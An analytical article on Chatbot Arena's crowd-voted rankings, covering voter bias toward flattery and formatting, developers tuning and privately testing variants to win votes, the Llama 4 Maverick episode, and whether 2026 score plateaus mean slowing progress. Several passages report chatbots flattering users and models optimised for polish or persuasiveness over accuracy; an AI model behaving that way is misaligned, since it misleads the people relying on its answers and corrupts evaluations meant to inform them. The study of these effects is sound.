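A quick blind vote probably favours flattery more than long use does, because visitors usually vote before acting on the answer. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with delayed feedback, argues that ratings given on the spot can reward a chatbot for making people expect a good outcome, whether or not they get one. For example, a business owner may be delighted when a model praises their plan, then find out a year later that nobody wants the product.

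Anonymity also makes flattery harder to recognise. Someone who uses the same assistant every day eventually notices that it calls every plan excellent, and can start to ignore the praise. In a battle, the voter doesn't know which model gave the compliment, and the next prompt goes to a different pair. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for this kind of learning. Despite its slant, their standard chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, and the effect was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly. They explain this by saying that users who expect a chatbot to agree with them make allowances for it.

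Few studies directly compare early and late judgements. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) installed a browser extension for eight people who used chatbots in their daily lives. It prompted them to rate a conversation soon after it ended, and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell for 32 of these conversations and rose for eight.

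One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had told her or him, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. A vote taken straight after the chat would have counted in the model's favour. But eight people is a very small sample, and the fall in trust, one of five qualities the researchers tested, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Asking people to reconsider may also have made them more critical. One said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of the chatbot's tendency to affirm her.

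A much larger study of warmth, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), had 1,996 people rate conversations over a month with models that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking models were more likeable and engaging on average, but their appeal declined with use, and the most intense ones were less popular than the moderate ones. The researchers concluded that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour later.

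Ibrahim and colleagues found no such decline for sycophancy. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with an affirming chatbot consistently gave it higher helpfulness ratings than others gave a neutral or challenging one. They felt increasingly understood by it, even though it stored nothing between sessions. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral chatbot.

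The kind of question may explain part of the difference. A colleague can correct a false statement about a workplace policy within days. Advice about ending a friendship is rarely tested this way, and the person who took it may never learn how a franker answer would have turned out. None of these studies followed up with Arena's own voters, but asking them again a month later might not change the result for requests for personal advice.

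## What happens when developers tune models to win votes?

Voters' tastes for length, confidence and agreement matter more when developers cater to them. Developers have a reason to do so, because a high place in the ranking attracts publicity and customers. They can also learn a good deal from Arena about what its voters like. They can train a model on past votes, or test many private variants on the site and release the one that wins most often. A developer could also cheat by arranging votes for its own model, but it can gain a lot without breaking any rules. The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

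### How a small preference grows in training

Arena has released several large datasets of battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. A developer can use them to build a reward model like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment, then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly on it. Companies also see the prompts Arena sends to their servers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that developers could also request 20% of the data from battles involving their models, including the votes.

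A reward model learns which answers win from votes that don't include the voters' reasons. If answers like Model B's usually beat answers like Model A's, the reward model will give high scores to headings and friendly offers of help, even when the price of the jacket is wrong. Training on those scores changes the chatbot fastest in whatever way is easiest, such as adding headings, which takes no knowledge. Getting every discount right is harder and may take a better model.

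In an invented example, a reward model gives one point for each unit of accuracy and half a point for each unit of polish. The chatbot's possible answers to a prompt vary four times as widely in polish as in accuracy, because it has the same knowledge each time but can present it in many ways. If accuracy and polish vary independently along bell curves, the share of the gain in reward that comes from polish is

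(0.5 × 4)² / ((0.5 × 4)² + (1 × 1)²) = 4/5

So polish accounts for 80% of the improvement, even though the reward model gives a unit of accuracy twice the weight of a unit of polish. Training also adds polish to nearly every answer, including answers to people who have never visited Arena, although polish may have decided only a few close battles among the original votes.

Developers can limit this effect with other rewards, such as automatic checks of maths and code. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that a reward based on users' approval can weaken the influence of those other rewards.

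### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some people who tried Maverick elsewhere found it much less impressive. Testers then discovered that Meta had not released the version on Arena, which it had optimised for conversation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

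Arena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). Arena also said it was updating its policies to support fair, reproducible evaluations, and it added the downloadable version of the model to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd.

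Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. Neither point explains why Meta advertised the score of one version and released another.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. Length and formatting seem to explain only part of its advantage. Voters may also have liked its chatty tone, or it may have been better at conversation. Because Meta didn't release it, outside researchers couldn't test it on the usual benchmarks to find out.

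In Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026, the released version is 260th of 427 models. Hundreds of newer models have joined the ranking, so this position doesn't mean that voters have changed their minds. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that tracks the model's benchmark results, shows a similar fall, from 15th of 101 models at release to 160th of 248 later. Both rankings now place it roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the way down. The model Meta released therefore ranks about as high in votes as on benchmarks, and the version tuned for voters looks like the exception.

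### Private tests and unequal access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs and 12 co-authors published at the end of April 2025, examined how developers used Arena before releasing their models. Cohere has its own models on Arena, and the study began after its researchers noticed that one of these models was appearing in few battles.

From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day. It asked the anonymous models who had made them, then voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the ranking. In 5,864 battles on the main site, they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller sample from the image section included another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify themselves, and 14 variants did not identify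 their makers.

The researchers suspected that the practice was older. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google version took the lead the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in that week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for. It had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the published policy had not made this clear. The study shows that developers used private testing very unequally, but it does not show that Arena turned anyone away.

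Unequal testing also gives some developers more data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. These daily rates are rough because they come from samples of 100 to 200 battles. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of them. That may be a good reason, but the practice still gives those labs more prompts.

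The two sides also disagreed about how much data went to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from whether open-weight models, which people can download under more restrictive terms, count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for models with fully open licences and another 29.7% for open-weight models. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Under either total, companies with closed models received about 60% of the data.

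The researchers also accused Arena of removing models without notice. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. The share was 88% for open-weight models, 89% for fully open ones and 80% for proprietary ones. The difference between open and proprietary models is modest, and any arena has to retire old models to make room for new ones.

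Removing models can still distort the ranking if visitors' questions change, because a retired model's score reflects only the old questions. The researchers simulated four models, changing the main task halfway through and withdrawing one model at that point. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed. But they had given the models very uneven skills. One beat the withdrawn model 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation doesn't show how much removals have changed Arena's ranking. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

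### Does training on Arena's data help?

To test how much the extra data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of time. Arena data made up 0% of the training data for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of maths, code, multilingual and instruction-following examples.

The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from visitors' requests. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

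| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, taking it from about 205 Elo points behind its opponent to level with it. Its MMLU score hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena.

Arena objected that this was not a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained for this kind of prompt would gain as much with human voters. GPT-4o's judgments may also differ from those of human voters. Arena is right that nobody has demonstrated a 112% gain on the live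 site.

The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the improvement was superficial. Training a model to answer visitors' requests could make it much more useful in conversation without helping it answer multiple-choice history questions. A better comparison would have used open-ended requests from people who had never visited Arena, since improvement on those too would show that the model had learned something general.

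Repeated prompts give developers another reason to want recent data. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January 2025. A company that had trained on the December prompts would therefore have already trained on some of the January ones. Arena reduces this advantage by limiting how much the most frequently repeated prompts count.

### How much does luck add?

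Private testing can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score includes some random error, and the variant with the highest score has probably been lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve,

expected gain = c × σ

where σ is the standard error of each score and c is the average height of the best of N random draws, measured in standard errors. The value of c is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

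The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the standard error of a model's score as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes per variant, that is 6.3 points. A developer that tests 27 equally good variants can therefore expect the best score to be about 13 points too high. That is nearly twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

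The disagreement on this point was smaller than it seemed. The paper's appendix calculates a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain. The formula above gives 14 points, and Arena's own simulation, based on real battles, gave about 11.

Cohere also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model that can interpret images. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the two scores were not meaningfully different. The strategy works because of this chance variation, since a developer could publish only the higher score and keep the extra 17 points.

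Arena's main reply was that fresh votes remove the error. New voters don't know which variant was lucky, so their votes pull its score back towards the true value. If the test votes still count after release, the remaining luck is roughly

original luck × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

If a model starts with 3,000 test votes, the 13 points it gained by luck shrink to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to just over 1 after 27,000. Arena is right that the luck fades, but its effect is largest just after a launch, when companies announce their scores.

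Arena said it would label such scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By this calculation, more than half of the gain from luck would remain when Arena removed the label. A developer that tested exactly ten equal variants could expect to gain about 10 points without getting the label.

Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which should prevent another case like Maverick's. But Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena didn't address cherry-picking in this reply, since a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the top scorer. He also wanted to see the hidden scores, which would show whether a company had one variant that scored well by luck or a whole family of models that voters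 liked.

### When voters really do prefer the winner

The most disputed number was a simulated gain of about 100 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports this inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The formula supports that objection, because the best of ten would be 100 points above average only if the scores had a standard deviation of 65 points. That is a lot of variation for versions of one model, given that only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

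But in practice variants differ, because developers train them on different data or with different settings. In the paper's example, their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table applies the formula to that figure, with 3,000 test votes per variant, and separates luck from voters' real preference for the winner.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part due to luck | Part due to real preference |
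|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

When variants differ this much, luck accounts for less than a tenth of the gain. With 27 variants, 4 points of the best one's gain come from luck and would eventually disappear as new votes came in. The other 38 points would remain because new voters would also prefer that variant.

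Nobody outside Arena and the developers knows how much private variants usually differ. Cohere compared two versions of its larger Aya Vision model that had both done well in internal tests, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. The margin of error on that 38-point gap is about 34 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. Arena has scores that could show how much variants usually differ, but its policy is to publish results only for public models.

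Arena sees no problem with developers choosing a variant that voters really prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7* says that helping developers select their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers suit the preferences of millions of people.

This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find the model that people most enjoy using. Asking readers is about the best way for a developer to choose between two models for writing condolence letters, for example. But a variant can win on manner as well as on accuracy. If manner accounts for half of the variation in the 27 variants' true scores, it accounts for about 19 of the 38 lasting points. Style control would remove only the part of those 19 points that comes from length and formatting.

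Even then, the winner would probably be more accurate than the average variant, so testing on Arena would have done some good. It does harm when votes lead a developer to reject a more capable variant. In the earlier maths example, voters' mild preference for one model's manner cancelled its rival's ten-point lead in accuracy. A developer choosing between those two models by Arena score alone would have about an even chance of picking the less accurate one.

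The evidence supports Arena on the 100-point figure and on its claim that the effect of luck fades. It does not support Arena's broader claim that any non-trivial gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, unless a more pleasing style counts as a substantial improvement.

### Arena's customers

Some of the developers that Arena ranks also buy its analyses of how users received their models. Annualised revenue from that service grew from $30 million around the start of 2026 to $100 million by June. The Next Web reported that, as Arena's chief executive acknowledged, customers pay for what they use and the revenue is not recurring, so it could fall quickly if a few large developers bought less.

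Investors have valued the company more highly at each round. It raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation in May 2025 and $150 million at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

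TechCrunch's interview with Arena, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, points to the conflict of interest in its title. Arena responds that it has "structural neutrality". In its October funding announcement, which IT之家 reported, the company argued that fixed tests stop working once models recognise them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

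Nobody has produced evidence that a payment changed a model's rank. The paid service also can't have caused the private testing that Singh and colleagues found in early 2025, because Arena didn't launch the service until that September. But the revenue now gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy when it decides how many private variants to allow or how much to disclose about them.

The service could also affect the ranking without favouritism. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, because Arena sells users' preferences back to the labs. A developer that pays for a detailed account of why its model lost can fix the model's mistakes, but can also adjust the model's manner. Rivals that can't afford the service have to work from the public data.

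The code that calculates Arena's scores is public, but Arena removes battles involving private variants from the data it releases. Researchers can therefore repeat the calculation on the published battles, but they can't see how many variants a developer tried or how the rejected ones scored.

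## Do arena scores show that frontier progress is slowing?

Arena's flat scores in 2026 don't by themselves show that AI progress slowed, because models improved rapidly over the same period on tests that check finished work. The top of Arena's text ranking hardly moved for much of the year. The leading frontier models were a few points apart, and some from early in the year scored as well as their successors.

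### The ranking of 22 November 2026

The table lists seven of the top ten models in Arena's text ranking that day.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Joined the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | October 2026 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | September 2026 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 | September 2026 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | June 2026 |
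| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 | February 2026 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,502 | November 2026 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 | April 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores one point higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released nine months later. With that gap, Opus 4.6 should get 50.1% of the votes when the two are compared. Fable 5.2's score is uncertain because the model had been in the ranking for only a few days. When Fable 5.1 was equally new in September, its score had a margin of error of 11 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. But even if Fable 5.2 were ten points ahead of Opus 4.6, it would get only 51.4% of the votes.

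Anthropic has eight of the top 15 places, Google four and Meta three. OpenAI has none, although Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) shows that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, joined the text ranking in the same update as Fable 5.2.

Further down the ranking, some older OpenAI models place above newer ones. GPT-4.5 Preview, from February 2025, is 96th, and a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 is 101st. GPT-5 (High), which joined the ranking that August, is 113th. Arena's page gives only these models' ranks, not their scores, so they may be only a few points apart.

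The top 15 models in Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts, which uses 3.1 million votes, are also within 22 points of each other, so casual questions are not the only cause of the close scores. Opus 4.6 is seventh, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are 11th and 15th. Fable 5.2 is not in the top 15.

### Who sees convergence in the scores

The best-known claim of convergence comes from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The 2025 edition charted the best Arena scores from January 2024 to February 2025. Bond, an investment firm, reproduced the chart in a report under the heading "AI Model Performance = Converging Rapidly".

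A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other, compared with about 97 points in the previous edition. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The report said capability was "no longer a clear differentiator" and predicted that companies would compete more on cost and reliability. In September, when the top ten text models were within 15 points of each other, IT之家 also called the competition at the top very close. It warned that the votes reflect subjective preference and are not an absolute test of ability.

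Companies can converge while all of them improve quickly, so convergence alone doesn't show a slowdown. Stanford HAI described the improvement in 2025 as rapid and didn't claim that progress had stalled. A reader could infer stagnation from its figures only by assuming that the leader wasn't improving.

The convergence also partly reversed. By 22 November, Google's best model had 1,527 points, Meta's had 1,512 and Anthropic's had 1,507, and no other company had a model above 1,493. The gap between the first- and fourth-ranked companies was at least 34 points, up from 22 in March.

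A company's best arena score can stay flat simply because the company hasn't released a new model. Meta's best score was 1,335 in March, and Stanford HAI described its performance as flat since early 2025, which it attributed to a lack of competitive releases. Eight months later, Meta's best score was 177 points higher.

Some of Stanford HAI's comparisons are harder to defend because they express gaps as percentages of the score, and the scale's zero point is arbitrary. For example, it says Claude Opus 4.6 led the best open-weight model by 49 points, or 3.4%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same 49 points would be a lead of 10.8%, even though no votes had changed. It would be clearer to say that the leader should get 57% of the votes between the two models.

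### The top score since 2023

Arena, which has published the full history of its rankings, reports that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in early 2026. Part of that rise reflects which models were available to vote on, since GPT-4 was added only after the first ranking.

The top score alone rose less. The first three rows of the table come from Stanford HAI, which used the style-controlled version of Arena's history. The fourth comes from IT之家 and the last from Arena.

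| Date | Top model | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,322 | |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1,405 | 47 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 90 |
| 6 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 8 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 95 |

During the plateau, from March to September 2026, the top score rose by four points. This followed the fastest sustained rise in the table, and the next leader then raised the top score by 20 points in 11 weeks. The margins of error on the last two scores are about 5 and 10 points, so the most recent pace could be anywhere from about 40 to 150 points a year, compared with an average of 58 over the whole period. Six months is too short to establish a new trend, since the top score often depends on when one or two companies release a model.

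Arena also changed its methods between these dates. It introduced new weights and vote filters in 2025. In January 2026 it applied the filters more consistently to all votes, which Arena says changed the rankings only slightly, and in May it added votes from direct chats. The switch to style control shouldn't affect the table much, because Stanford HAI used style-controlled scores throughout.

The site's design can also affect scores. In May 2025 a new interface let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that both received the previous round's winning answer as context. LMArena (2025) compared scores based only on the first vote of each session with scores based on all votes. Including the later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so the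 new interface had changed what the site tested.

The higher-scoring version of Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, 1,505 in September and 1,503 in November. This is only a rough check, but adding direct-chat votes that year doesn't seem to have shifted the top of the scale much. The 24-point rise in the top score since March is therefore probably a real gain in voters' preference.

Comparisons over several years are less reliable. Mixtral 8x7B, which LMArena was still using as the fixed point of its scale in 2025, ranked 360th in November 2026. LMArena probably never pairs today's leaders with it, so the measured gap between them and Mixtral depends on a long chain of battles between models of intermediate age. Different visitors judged those battles at different times, using different prompts.

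### Tests that rose steeply

Scores on other measures of capability rose quickly while the top models' Arena scores moved closer together. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer, rose from about 12% to 66.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Frontier models also gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions experts wrote to be hard for AI.

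Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it depends less on any single test. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that.

The contrast with Arena is sharpest on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

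In terms of odds, that is a 27-fold improvement in 13 months, which would be worth about 575 Elo points against a fixed opponent. Arena's top score rose by 122 points over a longer period, from February 2025 to November 2026. The conversion is rough, since completing a freelance project is different from winning an Arena battle, but the difference is too large for the choice of units to explain.

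The two measures also rank individual models differently. Anthropic's announcement lists Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's result, but Opus 5.5 is five points ahead on Arena.

Leading models also score close together on some fixed tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, Stanford HAI found that the top 15 models all answered at least 87% of the questions correctly and scored within about four percentage points of each other. When most models can answer most of the questions, their scores bunch together whether the grading relies on human judgment or an answer key.

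### How easy prompts compress a lead

Similarly, if two models in an arena both answer the jacket question correctly, the battle provides little evidence about which is more capable, even if only one of them could complete a week-long programming project.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose one model gives a noticeably better answer on 10% of visitors' prompts and wins 90% of those battles. On all other prompts the two models do equally well and split the votes. The better model's share of the vote is then

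0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54

which corresponds to a lead of 28 points. If the better model improves until it wins every battle on the prompts that separate the two, its share rises to 55% and its lead to 35 points. It can't go any higher, however capable the model becomes. In general, if a share s of prompts separates the two models, the largest possible lead is

400 × log₁₀((1 + s) / (1 − s))

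| Share of prompts that separate the models | Better model's share of votes | Lead if it wins 90% of those prompts | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 | 35 |
| 25% | 60% | 70 | 89 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 | 191 |
| 100% | 90% | 382 | No limit |

The limit on a model's lead depends on how good the weaker model already is. If visitors see no room for improvement in 90% of the weaker model's answers, no later model can lead it by more than 35 points unless visitors ask harder questions or notice differences they had missed. Early chatbots failed on many ordinary requests, so their successors could outscore them by a wide margin.

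Voters' mistakes and tastes reduce the lead further. If they pick the better answer 74% of the time, as in the maths battles that Jung and colleagues studied, the 28-point lead shrinks to 17. If they instead pick the better answer 90% of the time but like the weaker model's manner enough to give that model 54% of the other battles, the lead is only 3 points, and at 55% the weaker model is ahead.

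Nobody has measured the share of Arena's prompts that one of today's leading models answers better than another. In November 2025, Arena classed 5.5% of prompts as expert-level and about a third as hard. If two models differed in quality only on expert-level prompts, the lead could be at most 19 points, and if they differed only on hard prompts, it could be at most 120. These limits are very rough guides, because leading models may answer many hard prompts equally well and still differ on some easy ones.

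The calculation shows that a large difference in capability can produce a small lead, but it doesn't prove that this has happened. A slightly better model that won 54% of battles on every kind of prompt would have the same 28-point lead. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how the lead changes with task difficulty.

### The same models on larger tasks

Arena's web-development ranking offers some evidence, because visitors there ask for websites and apps instead of written answers. For the week ending 6 September 2026, IT之家 gave these scores and margins of error:

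| Model | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,504 ± 11 | 1,762 ± 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 ± 5 | 1,629 ± 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1,493 ± 5 | 1,661 ± 7 |

In text battles, Fable 5.1 was 3 points behind Fable 5, a difference well within the margin of error. In web development, it was 133 points ahead, enough to win about 68% of votes between the two. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other in text and 172 in web development. GPT-6 Astra came first in web development with 1,797 points, but by November it was outside the top 15 for text.

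Score gaps can be compared between Arena's rankings, because a gap of a given size between two models predicts the same share of votes in either one. IT之家 rightly advises against comparing the scores themselves, because each ranking is independent. A score of 1,762 in one ranking isn't better than 1,504 in the other.

Web-development visitors ask for a whole working product, which gives a model many more chances to go wrong, and they can see at once if a button doesn't work. This seems to explain the difference better than the subject of the prompts does. In the text ranking's coding category, where models also answer programming questions, the top ten were within 19 points that week.

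This evidence fits the idea that easy prompts compress the text scores, but other explanations are possible. A website's appearance is a large part of its appeal, so some of the 133 points may reflect better taste in design rather than better engineering. Companies may also have trained models more for long tasks than for conversation, in which case their chat answers may really have improved less. If chat voters like Fable 5.1's writing style less, that could also hide an improvement in its text answers.

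### Voters who became harder to please

Users often complain that chatbots are getting worse, which feeds the debate about whether progress has stalled. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) tested whether voters had instead become harder to please while the models stayed the same.

The analysis used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of frozen models. A model counted as frozen if its developer published it as a fixed, dated version or anyone could download its weights. The analysis excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because a company could change the model behind them.

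In their account, a voter has a minimum standard and presses "both are bad" when neither answer reaches it. A regression then estimated how often this happened for each pair over time:

chance of "both are bad" = usual level for that pair + b × months since May 2023

Because each pair has its own usual level, b measures how verdicts on the same two models changed and isn't affected by better models joining the site. Its value was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

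Harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, or changes to the site could also have caused this rise. The researchers tested each explanation, and the table shows some of their results.

| Votes or adjustment | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
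| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Individual voters' standards rose, so the trend was not simply a change in who was voting, such as sceptics replacing enthusiasts. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection. They found no sign that seeing a strong model in one battle made a voter harsher in the next, so if better AI raised people's standards, it did so gradually.

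Meanwhile, the average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers about as often as before. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

This can explain why satisfaction stays flat while models improve, but not why the leading models' scores are so close. Voters became harder to satisfy in 2024, but they didn't get worse at picking the stronger model. Between January and August, "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by about 14 percentage points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, but it was roughly steady from December 2023.

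If Arena counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as the researchers did in their own ratings, a rise in these votes will pull scores closer together. In the 14 long-running pairs, the rise would shrink a lead by about an eighth, for example from 24 points to 21, which is too little to explain why the top scores are so close.

The researchers also showed how to correct for the change in standards. For each of 18 frequently judged frozen models, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this change from the model's own results reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19, which suggests that the change was largely common to all models. A site that keeps some frozen models in its battles could use them as a fixed reference.

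The data can't show whether voters demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its faults. They also can't prove that better AI caused the change, because model quality rose almost exactly in step with time. The votes end in August 2024, two years before the plateau in the text ranking, so nobody knows whether voters' standards have kept rising at the same rate.

### Did scores rise too fast in 2025?

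Some people who follow AI benchmarks had the opposite worry in 2025, that Arena scores were rising faster than capability. They started from a trend line in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which predicts a frontier model's Arena score from its release date:

score = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

The line rises by about 159 points a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or about 2025.6, so its predicted score is 1,406. Several models from that year scored higher than predicted.

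| Model | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,384 | 1,455 | +71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,375 | 1,418 | +43 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 1,406 | 1,442 | +36 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 1,406 | 1,430 | +24 |

One proposed explanation is that models had become more persuasive. Many prompts have no clear answer, so training on human approval could teach a model to sound convincing, and voters would reward that. The two models furthest above the line, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether chatbots encourage users' delusions.

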